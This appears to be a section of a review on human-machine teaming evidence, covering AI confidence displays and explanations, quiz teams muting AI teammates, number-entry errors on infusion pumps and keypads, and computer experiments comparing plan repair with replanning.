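Confidence displays show an operator a number with each piece of advice, and their usefulness depends on how reliable that number is. Warmsley and colleagues modeled their experiment on an earlier one, which found that showing an image classifier's confidence did not raise trust in it. They suspected that the confidence scores were the problem. A classifier's raw score for its chosen label is often high even when the label is wrong, so they trained a second network to predict whether each label was right.

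Sixteen engineers and scientists took part, in two rounds of eight. Each worked through 50 images with the raw scores and 50 with the learned ones, and both classifiers were right 80% of the time. Before each decision, the screen showed whether the machine needed assistance. The participant then had five seconds to take over; otherwise, the machine's label was final. Afterwards, the participant saw the label, the confidence score and the team's updated result, and rated their trust.

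In the first round, learned self-assessment cut needless takeovers from 9.37 to 4.1 per session and uncorrected machine errors from 4.75 to 2.37. Team accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, and trust was about 34% higher. The second round used predicted trust as well as the machine's confidence to decide when to ask for help. This also reduced both needless takeovers and uncorrected errors, and trust was about 52% higher. The two classifiers were equally accurate, so the gain came from better requests for help. People saw the confidence score only after deciding, so it could affect their decisions on later images but not the current one.

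The task was unusually favorable to this remedy. The images showed clear, single objects such as ships and horses, so a person who took over could label almost any of them correctly. A dispatcher, by contrast, can't see at a glance that a route needs 0.8 tonnes more fuel than the aircraft has. The team lost points only if the person took over when the machine was right or let a wrong label stand, so looking at an image did not affect the score. The researchers also recruited all participants from their own employer, HRL Laboratories, and have a patent application pending for the system.

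A confidence score may work less well when an operator has to compare several machines. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied quiz teams that each had two AI teammates, built by different people. When the two disagreed, choosing the one with the higher confidence was little better than guessing, as one system's 93% was not directly comparable with another's 87%. Teams used confidence to settle only about 11 of 307 disagreements, and they got the right answer in about half of those.

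### Explanations

An explanation can give an operator something to check, or it can just sound convincing. In the quiz tournaments, explanations that cited particular clues in the question helped teams give up wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made an explanation persuasive mostly differed from those that predicted a correct answer. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question predicted that the AI was right, while quotations and wording that resembled the question swayed people more. Only grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both persuasiveness and correctness.

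These are associations, because the researchers did not vary the explanations at random, and easier questions may have produced better explanations. Other experiments have given mixed results. Gor and colleagues summarise work in which explanations led some people to defer without evaluating the advice, and other work in which they reduced over-reliance by showing where an AI might fail. The transparent display tested in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, described earlier, gave no clear benefit.

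The dispatcher might find a fluent paragraph about the storm's shape more persuasive but less helpful than a bare fuel figure that she can check.

### Time to think before the advice arrives

When advice arrives after a person has looked at the evidence, they have to weigh it against what they already think. Baker and colleagues tested 17 people in a virtual-reality drone task. As the drone flew over a landscape, a marker appeared over each object, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. People had about two and a half seconds to give their own answer, and knew that the AI could be wrong. The AI was fast but less accurate in one condition, and slow but more accurate in the other.

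When the AI was right, people answered correctly 87.1% of the time with the fast version and 90.3% with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% and 61.1%. There were only two possible answers, so people rejected about half of the fast AI's wrong advice, whereas someone who copied it blindly would have scored close to zero. Baker and colleagues' description of the response to the fast AI as "blind compliance" is therefore too strong.

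The experiment also cannot show that delay caused the improvement, because the slow AI was more accurate. People may follow an accurate AI more readily, even when it errs, which would make the benefit of delay look smaller than it is. They also had more practice at spotting the less accurate AI's errors. A fair test would change the timing and keep the accuracy the same.

Baker and colleagues also combined their participants' individual answers into simulated groups of eight. When the AI's advice was wrong, groups reached 100% accuracy with the slow AI and about 74% with the fast one. Participants advised by the fast AI made more similar errors, so adding people to a group corrected fewer of them. The group members never spoke to each other, so these results don't show how discussion would have affected accuracy.

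Designers can also force a pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before they received or accepted an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chose software by user satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective designs. A pause also uses up part of the recovery window. A dispatcher with eight minutes to turn an aircraft around can spend thirty seconds forming her own view, but a driver leaving the lane doesn't have that much time.

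### Quiz teams that could mute their AI

In tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. In one type of question, any player or AI could interrupt with an answer, and a wrong interruption could lose points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could therefore mute an AI to stop it from answering for the rest of the game. Muting resembles switching a pump to manual, because the team had to decide before seeing the AI's next action.

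Muting AI teammates helped eight of the nine teams, and teams captured 79% of the points that perfect muting would have gained. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in rounds of twenty. One strong team muted too aggressively and lost useful answers from its AI teammates.

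The second type of question tested how teams used AI advice. Each team first agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams that began with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases, and teams that began with the right answer abandoned it for a wrong one in 1.7%.

Both figures look low partly because most cases were easy. In 604 of the 666 cases where a team began with the right answer, at least one AI agreed with it. In the other 62, the team gave up its right answer 12.9% of the time. Most teams that began with a wrong answer were unsure of it, and these teams missed a correct AI answer only 1.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% for teams that were confident in a wrong answer. In the only 31 cases where one AI supported the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams kept the wrong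 answer 64.5% of the time.

A second AI added as a check can protect a person from the first AI's errors, but it can also agree with the person's own error and make that error harder to correct.

### Apologies and promises

After a visible error, a machine can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* summarises research on such repairs, which suggests that regaining trust may require different information from winning it initially. People may also attribute a failure to a temporary cause outside the machine, and so keep relying on the machine. But few of the six studies in that review measured what people did after an error, and none formally compared people's reliance with the machine's performance.

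The gap is serious because the dispatcher learns nothing about the next route from an apology alone. If "sorry, the last route was unsafe" makes her accept more routes while the radar feed is still late, she will accept more wrong ones as well as more right ones. "The radar feed failed at 21:10 and came back at 21:25" is more useful because she can work out which routes to doubt. A promise is worth believing only if something about the machine has changed. An experiment on trust repair should therefore follow the apology with both good and bad advice and measure how much of each people accept.

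### Are two heads better than the better one?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. They tended to fall short of the better one in tasks that called for a decision, and did better in tasks that called for creating something. They also tended to outperform the better one when it was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

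One explanation is that someone who is good at the task can also recognise when the AI is wrong. A weaker person overrides a strong AI too often, as the workers who answered quiz questions with GPT-4o did in the experiment by Kong and colleagues. The meta-analysis gives an average across many tasks, so an airline can't use it to determine whether its dispatchers improve on its planner. The airline would need to know how the planner's original routes would have turned out, which is difficult once a dispatcher has changed them.

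The quiz tournaments are an exception to the average. Teams began with the right answer 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Together they reached 81.7%. At least one of the two AI teammates was right on 77.6% of questions, so even someone who always picked the better AI answer would have done slightly worse than the real teams. Including the people's own first answers raised that coverage by only 3.6 percentage points. Much of the people's contribution came from choosing between the AIs. When the two AIs disagreed, people's success in picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

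The writers of these questions designed them so that people and AI would have different strengths, which favours the combination. The AI agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have overtaken. If the agents had been right 95% of the time, people would have had much less to add and more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Later reviews have not settled whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common. Gor and colleagues cite a systematic review from 2025 that found under-reliance more often than over-reliance. The 2026 review of six studies found over-reliance that persisted after errors. Both occurred in the first round of Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, where people made about nine needless takeovers and let almost five errors through.

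### Errors every few minutes

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and nobody could be hurt. The quiz players played for about two hours per session, and the best team in each tournament won $150 in gift cards. Some participants also learned almost immediately whether the machine had been right, whereas a dispatcher may wait hours to find out and may never learn whether a route she rejected would have worked.

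The machines also failed far more often than most organisations would tolerate. The image classifiers were wrong one time in five, Shaw's bad drone three times in ten, and the quiz agents between 20% and 70% of the time. High error rates let researchers study responses to errors in short sessions. If a machine made one error in 1,000 decisions, a session of 50 decisions would contain no errors about 95% of the time. At 15 seconds a decision, each participant would need about 42 hours to see ten errors.

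Frequent errors could distort the results by keeping participants alert, so that they catch errors an operator would miss after a month without any. The errors could also lower trust so far that participants reject more good advice than an operator would. Either effect could change which remedy works best, since a request for help means something different to someone who sees it ten times an hour than to someone who sees it twice a year.

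## Experiments on data-entry slips

People make fewer errors when typing numbers than the machines made in the trust experiments, so researchers have inserted slips deliberately, used difficult tasks to cause them, or simulated them on a computer.

### Which slips change a number most

Most slips on a keypad come from leaving out a key, pressing one twice, pressing the wrong one or pressing two in the wrong order. How much a slip matters depends on where in the number it happens. If the dispatcher means to type 6.8 and the decimal point does not register, the planner receives 68. Doubling the 6 gives 66.8, but doubling the 8 gives 6.88, which hardly matters. Swapping the digits gives 8.6, only 26% too high, while swapping a digit with the decimal point turns 24.5 into 2.45. An extra or missing zero turns 50 into 500 or 5.

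Operators can also enter a correct number in the wrong field. Suppose a nurse has to give 1 mL of a drug at 99 mL an hour. If she swaps the two figures, the rate is 99 times too low. If she has to give 58 mL over 60 minutes and swaps those figures, the rate is only 7% too high. Choosing milligrams instead of micrograms makes a dose a thousand times too large.

Wiseman, Cairns and Cox (2011), in *A Taxonomy of Number Entry Error*, collected 350 errors from 20 people and sorted them into 21 types. In one task, people had to hold two numbers in memory at once, and they left 226 of 600 entries wrong. In the other, they could see the number they were typing but had to listen for a change in a repeating tone, and they left 26 of 600 wrong. They corrected 64 errors with the number in view but only 35 in the memory task, despite making far more errors there. The tasks also differed in other ways.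 A dispatcher who hears a fuel figure on the radio and types it a minute later is in much the same position as the people in the memory task, because she has nothing on her screen to compare it with.

### Numbers that devices should refuse

No number has two decimal points, so an entry of 1.2.3 must be an error. Thimbleby and Cairns (2010), in *Reducing number entry errors*, found that many devices accept it anyway. One syringe pump read it as 1.3, another pump as 1.2 and a pocket calculator as 1.23. A calculator for estimating kidney function ignored the points and used 123. Microsoft Excel treated it as text, which its sum function leaves out of the total without a warning.

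Device logs usually record the number the device used, not the keys the person pressed, so an investigator who finds 68 in a pump's log cannot tell whether the nurse missed the decimal point or the pump failed to register it.

Thimbleby and Cairns built an interface that checks after every keystroke whether the entry can still become a valid number, and beeps if it can't. Its rules come mostly from American guidance on writing drug doses, which requires 0.5 instead of .5 and 5 instead of 5.0. Thimbleby and Cairns added rules against second decimal points and unnecessary leading zeros.

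They then estimated how many factor-of-ten errors these rules would stop, counting any entry that was at least ten times too large or too small. A program worked through the ways of mistyping each number from 0.01 to 99.99. Each keystroke had a small chance of being wrong, and a wrong key either changed the number or ended the entry too soon. With 1% of keystrokes wrong, the rules blocked 33% of factor-of-ten errors if early endings were half as common as other slips, and 53% if they were ten times as common. Changing the keystroke error rate made little difference. Two further programs, using different methods, gave similar results.

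Thimbleby and Cairns summarise this as roughly halving the errors, which holds only if early endings are common. The simulation also treated all numbers as equally likely, so nine in ten were 10 or more, but real doses are not distributed that way. Wiseman and colleagues found that the kinds of error discussed in the 2010 paper made up less than 6% of the errors they collected, although their memory task probably produced more errors of other kinds than ordinary typing would.

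Format rules catch a slip only when it leaves a malformed number. If someone misses the decimal point, the rules block 05 typed for 0.5 but accept 68 typed for 6.8. In one case, a nurse entered 68 instead of 6.8 on a pump, and the patient died the next day.

### Corrections that make a number worse

Suppose the dispatcher means to enter 6.8. She types 6, hits the decimal point twice, notices, presses delete once and types 8. If the device ignored the second point, her correction deletes the only one it recorded, and the number becomes 68.

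Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, simulated such corrections on eight designs, with 100 million entries on each. Two common commercial designs, including the one in this example, recorded some wrong numbers even when the simulated operator noticed every slip. A design with no delete key, which required the operator to clear the number and start again, did slightly better than one with a delete key that worked properly.

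Designs that also checked the number gave the best results. One accepted only entries within a factor of five of the number the operator intended. A real device has no access to the intended number, so this result shows what a range check could achieve with perfect information. The simulation also counted every wrong number as equally harmful, whether it was 6.9 or 68.

### Where the figure of 3.5% comes from

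The 2015 paper reports that about 3.5% of the numbers people enter on conventional numeric keyboards are wrong without their noticing. The figure comes from an experiment by Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2011), in *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection*. They asked 22 people to enter 100 numbers with a keypad and 100 with four keys that raised or lowered the number in large or small steps, and analysed the results for 18 of them. Both sets of keys were pictures on a screen that people clicked with a mouse, which is not how most people use a numeric keyboard.

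People left an average of 3.61 errors per 100 numbers on the keypad and 1.56 with the up-down keys. These totals include some of the four errors that the researchers planted by making the software repeat a key press, as a faulty key might. On the keypad, people missed an average of 1.72 planted errors and about 1.9 of their own. With the up-down keys, they missed 0.28 planted errors and about 1.3 of their own.

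The 3.5% figure is therefore nearly twice the rate at which these people made and missed their own errors. The planted slips also account for about 70% of the difference between the two methods. They still show how poorly people checked the keypad's display, since people missed 43% of planted slips with the keypad, compared with 7% with the up-down keys. Eye tracking suggests this was because, with the keypad, people looked at the keys for 271 seconds and at the display for only 26. With the up-down keys, they had to watch the number change, and looked at the display for 553 seconds.

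### Keypads, keys and dials

*A Performance Review of Number Entry Interfaces* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2013) compared five methods on a physical device. Each of 33 students used each method to enter 20 numbers from the logs of hospital syringe pumps. *Assessing the Usability of Six Data Entry Mobile Interfaces for Caregivers* (Ehrler, Haller and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial on a smartphone. The analysis included 146 hospital staff, who entered pulse, temperature and breathing rate with six methods in random order.

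| Year and method | Seconds per number | Numbers left wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2011: keypad | 1.7 | 3.6% |
| 2011: up-down keys | 8.2 | 1.6% |
| 2013: keypad | 4.1 | 0.9% |
| 2013: up-down keys | 16.4 | 2.1% |
| 2013: a pair of keys for each digit | 6.8 | 2.6% |
| 2013: arrow keys and a cursor | 8.0 | 0% |
| 2013: dial | 10.7 | 3.5% |
| 2015: keypad | 3.4 | 2.5% |
| 2015: stepper buttons | 6.0 | 1.8% |
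| 2015: scrolling wheel | 6.9 | 2.8% |
| 2015: circle designed by computer scientists | 6.7 | 7.0% |
| 2015: chart designed by caregivers | 8.6 | 6.1% |
| 2015: handwriting recognition | 10.5 | 15.6% |

The keypad was the fastest method in every experiment, but its accuracy varied. It was less accurate than up-down keys in 2011 and more accurate in 2013, though the only statistically significant difference in uncorrected errors that year was between the arrow keys and the dial. The arrow keys had no uncorrected errors in 660 numbers, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%. In the smartphone trial, the keypad was the most accurate method for pulse, with 0.7% of entries wrong. For temperature, which needs a decimal point, it left 3.0% wrong, compared with 1.6% for the stepper buttons.

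The evidence on the size of errors is more consistent. In the 2011 experiment, people left out the decimal point 28 times on the keypad and never with the up-down keys, and the average error was 71 on the keypad and 0.93 with the up-down keys. In the 2013 experiment, all four of the keypad errors that the researchers graded for size at least doubled or halved the number, compared with 9 of the 48 graded errors on the other methods. More than half of the uncorrected errors in that experiment were an extra zero, such as 4.05 for 4.5, and none of these happened on the keypad. People may have made these errors by confusing tenths with hundredths, which better keys would not prevent. The smartphone trial recorded only whether each number was right, so its results do not show which method had the most dangerous errors.

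A hospital choosing a pump should consider the size of entry errors as well as their rate. A dial that leaves 3% of numbers wrong is safer than a keypad that leaves 1% wrong if most of the dial's wrong numbers are off by a few per cent and most of the keypad's are off by a factor of ten. In an emergency, though, the extra seconds each dial entry takes could matter more.

### What each check would do with one wrong dose

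Suppose a doctor orders a drug for a baby at 0.8 mL an hour. The nurse types .8, without the zero, and the decimal point key does not register. The pump receives 8, ten times the order, and accepts it because the allowed range for this drug is 0.5 to 10 mL an hour.

A format check accepts 8. If the nurse had typed the zero, the pump would have received 08 and blocked it. Most false warnings from such a check are about harmless habits, such as typing 5.0 for 5. Thimbleby and Cairns worried that even these warnings could lead to errors, because a beep might embarrass the user and cause more slips, or the user might add digits until the device accepted the entry.

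A *hard limit*, which nobody at the bedside can override, would stop 80 but not 8. To stop every factor-of-ten error, the top of the permitted range must be less than ten times the bottom, and a range that covers both babies and adults can rarely be that narrow. A range based on the baby's weight could be that narrow. A wrong hard limit blocks a correct dose until someone changes the limit. Some systems accept only standard values, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. This stops many wrong digits but not factor-of-ten errors, because 2 and 20 are both on the list.

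A *soft limit* asks for confirmation but lets the nurse continue. Suppose the limit is 5, and 1,000 entries include 80 correct doses and 2 slips above it. The nurse then sees 82 warnings, 80 of them false. Someone who always presses "confirm" is right 98% of the time but lets both slips through. These experiments did not measure how soon nurses develop that habit.

Reading the value back could catch the mistaken 8 if the nurse pays attention and remembers the order. Thimbleby and Cairns suggest a spoken version that would say "no decimal point" when the entry has none. Speech has an advantage over a message on the display because people using a keypad seldom look at the display. A spoken readback would not help a nurse who had misread the order as 8, because she would hear the number she expected. It also interrupts every correct entry, so she may stop listening.

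With double entry, the nurse types the dose again and the pump compares the two numbers. Thimbleby and colleagues cite data-entry experiments in which checking by eye left 30 times as many errors as typing everything twice. The second entry would expose the missing decimal point unless the key failed again. If each entry has a 2% chance of a slip, and one in ten pairs of slips match, 4 wrong numbers in 100,000 get through. But if the nurse misreads one order in 1,000 and types the same wrong dose twice, another 100 in 100,000 get through. About half the warnings would come from a slip in the second entry when the first was right. These warnings still reflect real slips, so she has less reason to ignore them than warnings from a soft limit. The main drawback is the time the second entry takes.

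Comparing the entry with the doctor's electronic order would catch both the 8 and a misread order, but not an error by the doctor. It would also give a false warning if the doctor had just changed the dose by telephone. Hospitals often have two nurses check a calculation independently. Thimbleby and Cairns argue that the check must include the number the pump is using, because a correct calculation does not protect the patient if the pump has recorded a different number.

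### Nurses setting real pumps

In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) watched 12 nurses use one model of pump in a mock intensive-care unit. Wrong numbers accounted for 2 of the 36 failures and 1 of the 9 near-misses. The tasks required about 72 numbers, so the failure rate would be about 3% per entry, but with so few entries the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 10%. Nurses more often set up an infusion without starting it (five times) or missed an alarm or left its cause unfixed (seven times). One nurse ignored an alarm because the infusion seemed unaffected.

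Wan and colleagues recommend a second confirmation for the numbers but did not test it. If the confirmation only shows the same number again with an "OK" button, it is a soft limit that applies to every entry, and almost all of its warnings will be false alarms.

Software can also calculate some numbers for the operator. In *Improved usability of a multi-infusion setup using a centralized control interface* (Doesburg, Cnossen and colleagues, 2017), nine intensive-care nurses used a touchscreen that controlled three pumps, while nine others set each pump separately. Over 13 tasks, the touchscreen group averaged 0.9 errors per nurse and the other group averaged 2.9. Both groups made almost no errors when they only had to change a rate. Most of the difference came from tasks such as giving four units of insulin in 30 minutes, where the touchscreen calculated the rate and the separate pumps did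 not. The separate pumps also had confusing menus, so the calculation may not explain the whole difference.

### Familiarity, consequences and interruptions

Every student in the 2013 comparison had used a keypad before, but only 5 of the 33 had used up-down keys. A standard model of expert performance had predicted that a pair of keys for each digit would be slightly faster than the keypad, yet the students took twice as long with it, so some of the keypad's advantage may disappear with practice. However, Thimbleby and Cairns note that skilled users pay less attention to the display because they have learned what to expect. Skill also does not always transfer between devices. Some of the nurses studied by Wan and colleagues had trouble because the pump worked differently from their usual one.

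Errors in these experiments could not harm a patient. A nurse who knows that a wrong dose could kill may check more carefully than a student entering numbers in return for a gift voucher, but she also enters doses every day and almost always gets them right. In 2013, the researchers told half the students to be fast and half to be accurate, and found no statistically significant difference in errors. This suggests that asking people to be careful has a limited effect, though the experiment did not test how they behave when a life is at risk.

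Interruptions are the most serious omission. Ehrler and colleagues kept them out of the smartphone trial and showed each number on the same screen as the keys, whereas a nurse on a ward may read a dose from a chart and answer a question before typing the dose. Interruptions can also expose faults in a device. One of the syringe pumps that Thimbleby and Cairns examined silently cleared a partly typed number after about four seconds, so a nurse who looked away and then finished typing would enter only the remaining digits. People who type without pausing would almost never encounter this fault, however many numbers they entered.

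## Computer experiments comparing plan repair with replanning

When the dispatcher discovers a wrong fuel figure or hears that an airfield has closed, software may have to change every plan that depended on it. Researchers compare ways of doing this by taking a working plan, breaking it (for example, by cancelling a flight) and giving each method the same broken plan. They then record how often each method produces a working plan, how long it takes and how much of the old plan it changes.

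Computers can repeat a comparison of plan repair with replanning thousands of times under identical conditions. But researchers count changed actions or bookings as a stand-in for the burden on people, and none of these experiments measured the burden itself. This is a serious weakness because moving a museum visit counts as one change, the same as replacing a flight that four friends have also booked.

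### Plans that break before they start

In their 2006 experiments, Fox and colleagues changed the starting conditions or the goals after the software had made a plan, so the plan broke before anyone had carried out any of it. Their repair method, adapted from a planning program called LPG, was more efficient than replanning and kept more of the old plan.

Tewari quotes figures from one of their test problems, DriverLog-Time, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages. Repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. The first step matters because people are most likely to have prepared for it. These two percentages come from a single kind of problem and are not averages for the whole study. Tewari also reports that replanning kept as little as 15–20% of a plan, and that the advantage of repair grew with problem size.

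### Plans that break halfway

In 2020, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman repeated the comparison with plans that broke during execution (*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*). Their program, SHOPFIXER, works with a *hierarchical planner*, which divides a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions that someone can carry out. For the freight flight, the planner would divide "serve the islands" into a task for each island, then divide "deliver the part to Birch" into flying there, landing and unloading. If the landing becomes impossible, SHOPFIXER first looks for another way to deliver the part, and reconsiders the whole tour only if it finds none.

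The experiments used 70 problems about filling factory orders, driving rovers on Mars and pointing satellites, with ten random disruptions for each. SHOPFIXER was faster than planning from scratch. However, Goldman and colleagues write that its time was compared with the time taken to find the original plan. This could overstate the time saved, because a planner that starts partway through a task has less left to plan.

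They also adapted Fox and colleagues' LPG method to plans that break midway. The adapted version was clearly faster than replanning on the factory problems. It had no clear advantage on the rover and satellite problems, since LPG could usually make a whole new rover plan in about 0.02 seconds. Both repair methods kept the new plan closer to the old one than replanning did.

SHOPFIXER must record why each action is in the plan, which takes extra time even if nothing goes wrong. If recording takes 1 second and repair saves 5 seconds when a plan breaks, SHOPFIXER saves time overall only if more than one plan in five breaks. Goldman and colleagues found the extra time manageable. An operator might accept it even when plans seldom break, because she has more time before take-off than after a disruption.

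They measured similarity by compression instead of counting actions. If two plans are alike, a compression program can store both in little more space than one. Where C is the compressed size and xy is one plan followed by the other, the distance is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)))/max(C(x), C(y))

If each plan compresses to 100 bytes and the two together compress to 130, the distance is 0.3. Unlike a count of changed actions, this measure can reflect the order of actions, and it treats swapping one truck for another as a smaller change than swapping a truck for a boat. It may still be a poor guide to what people have to do, since changing "land at 09:00" to "land at 06:00" alters one character but would require the crew to get up three hours earlier.

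### What counts as a repair

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* tests SHOPFIXER against two other hierarchical methods, IPyHOPPER and REWRITE. The three methods solve different sets of problems because they define repair differently.

In one test case, a satellite's instrument loses its calibration after the satellite has calibrated it and pointed it at a target. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER treat the preparation as a failed task and calibrate the instrument again. REWRITE requires the completed and new actions to form a single plan that the planner's rules would have allowed from the start. It finds no repair because those rules always put an observation between two calibrations.

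SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER differ in how they handle conditions attached to whole tasks. Suppose the airline's rule is to fly parts to Birch only when the boat is not running, and the boat starts running again. IPyHOPPER would leave the flight in the plan because it is still possible. SHOPFIXER would treat the delivery as broken and look for another way to make it. SHOPFIXER's stricter check is useful if the rule saves money, but a nuisance if the mechanic is already waiting at the airfield.

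Each problem had 50 random disruptions, and each run had a 300-second limit. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER repaired every satellite plan, while REWRITE repaired only some. In the 1,000 rover runs, the paper reports 99 failures for REWRITE, 97 for IPyHOPPER and 35 for SHOPFIXER, although its table of success rates implies only 75 for IPyHOPPER and 27 for SHOPFIXER. On the factory problems, SHOPFIXER and REWRITE succeeded every time, and IPyHOPPER ran out of time in about 3% of runs. REWRITE did well there partly because the researchers had added an action that resets an order, which allowed a task to be restarted within the rules.

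The methods also failed in different ways. REWRITE proved that 97 of its 99 failed rover cases had no repair under its definition, whereas IPyHOPPER ran out of time on 78 of its 97 failures. A dispatcher can ask for a new plan once she has proof that no repair exists, but she has to keep waiting if the program is still searching after five minutes.

IPyHOPPER was generally faster on small problems, while SHOPFIXER handled large ones better. REWRITE was often the slowest, but the researchers had to write their own version of it and warned readers not to rely on its times. The team included developers of SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER but none of REWRITE's. They compared success and speed, but not how much of each plan the repairs kept.

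### Cancelled flights, hotels and attractions

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of revising a travel itinerary after the traveller has accepted it. The replanner ignores the old itinerary. It uses a language model to extract the traveller's requirements, then a constraint solver to search for an itinerary that meets them all. The repair method, IPyHOPPER, uses no language model. In the third method, a language model edits the itinerary by adding, replacing or deleting items.

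Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 had a valid solution. In the other 125, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the right answer was that no itinerary could meet the request. In another 200 cases, two or three items from among the flights, hotels and attractions became unavailable at once, and all of these cases had a solution.

| Disruptions and method | Correct outcomes | Average changes | Itinerary kept |
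|---|---|---|---|
| Single: replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Single: replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Single: replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Single: hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Single: direct editing, best model | 88.6% | 1.0 | 92% |
| Compound: replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Compound: replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.5% | 9.1 | 57% |
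| Compound: replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 9.0 | 57% |
| Compound: hierarchical repair | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Compound: direct editing, best model | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% |

The last two columns cover only valid revised itineraries, and the methods did not all succeed on the same cases. Yuan and colleagues therefore also compared the 346 single-disruption cases in which both the repair method and the replanner with Gemini found a valid itinerary. Repair made one change in every case, while the replanner averaged 6.8, so on average nearly six of the replanner's changes were unnecessary.

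The experiment shows how many changes to expect when the replanner is not told to avoid them. It had no instruction to prefer the old hotel when it was still available. A planner can search from scratch and still favour plans close to the old one, as Saetti and Scala's method does, so the result does not show that replanning has to change so much.

The overall success rate also depends on what share of the requests the researchers made impossible. With DeepSeek, the replanner solved 338 of the 375 solvable cases and recognised 85 of the 125 impossible ones. Direct editing with the same model solved 318 and recognised all 125, which gave it the higher total. If one request in twenty had been impossible instead of one in four, the replanner would have had the higher success rate, about 89% to 86%.

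### Was replanning better for compound disruptions?

With several disruptions at once, the replanner using Gemini solved 186 of the 200 cases and hierarchical repair solved 178. Tewari cites this as an example of replanning overtaking repair when the damage is deep, as his model predicts, but the evidence is weak. The two methods had 167 solved cases in common, while the replanner alone solved 19 and repair alone solved 11. If the methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in five. With either of the other two language models, the replanner did worse than repair. Yuan and colleagues also caution that the groups of cases used different itineraries, so the number of disruptions may not explain the differences between the groups.

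Repair failed in 22 runs, including 12 that the researchers stopped after 300 seconds. Those 12 runs raised its average time to 20 seconds, while the other 188 averaged about 2.4 seconds. Half of all repair runs finished within 2.3 seconds. The replanner averaged 6.5 seconds and finished 95% of cases within about 8 seconds.

The two methods together solved 197 of the 200 cases, more than either did alone. Software could therefore try repair for ten seconds and replan if that produces no answer, which would keep most of the itinerary in most cases. It would also need to detect invalid repairs, or it would accept a bad itinerary that arrived quickly and never replan.

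The software received all the cancellations together, before the traveller set out, so no method had to deal with a flight already taken or a hotel that would hold a room for only ten more minutes. The researchers also reran some of the direct-editing cases that had failed because of errors such as an exhausted account with a model provider. Rerunning them is reasonable when comparing methods, but a traveller at an airport would have had no revised itinerary until somebody fixed the account.

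### Deciding whether to revise at all

In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, Borrajo and Veloso (2024) studied helpful surprises during simulated execution, such as someone handing a robot an object it was about to fetch. Their repair method deletes actions that are no longer needed. They compared it with software that made a new plan whenever the world differed from what the robot expected.

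Replanning took up to about 100 times as much computation as repair, but the robot often carried out slightly fewer actions with replanning. In one problem with 20 objects to collect, the original plan had 59 actions. The robot carried out 53 with repair and 49 with replanning. Repair's four extra actions might be acceptable in return for a faster plan, depending on how long each action takes.

The difference in computation is partly due to the replanner's poor rule for when to replan. In that problem, the robot noticed five new objects after every action. The repair method ignored them unless they affected the plan, while the replanner made a new plan each time. A replanner that first checked whether the objects affected the plan would have been much faster.

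### Revising a plan while the robot works

*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) tests that check and two other decisions that arise only during execution, using a simulated robot arm that discovers hidden objects as it works. In one task, the arm has to put groceries in a cupboard and mugs in a closed container, but when it opens the container it may find a phone where a mug should go.

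The software requests a correction only if the remaining plan leaves out something the new object requires, or if the object blocks a planned action. A phone elsewhere in the kitchen therefore needs no correction. An AI model generates any correction while the robot continues with actions that cannot interfere, such as putting the groceries in the cupboard while the mugs wait.

Finally, the correction has to be inserted at the right point in the plan. The robot must move the phone before it places the mug, but it can leave an extra grocery item that is not in the way until the end. The software removes any actions that the robot has completed in the meantime and keeps the rest in order.

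The robot completed 129 of 140 simulated tasks, or 92.1%. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method and ran each version on 40 kitchen tasks and 30 grill tasks, in which the robot cooks and serves meat.

| Version | Kitchen tasks completed | Grill tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Plans again for every new object | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Stops work while planning | 92.5% | 66.7% |
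| Always puts the correction first | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Always puts the correction last | 52.5% | 30.0% |
| Rewrites the whole remaining plan | 75.0% | 56.7% |

The correction's position in the plan mattered most. Neither fixed position worked well, because the robot may have to remove cooked meat from the grill before it starts the next batch but can cook newly found raw meat later. Rewriting the whole remaining plan was also less successful than inserting a correction, even though the same AI model wrote both.

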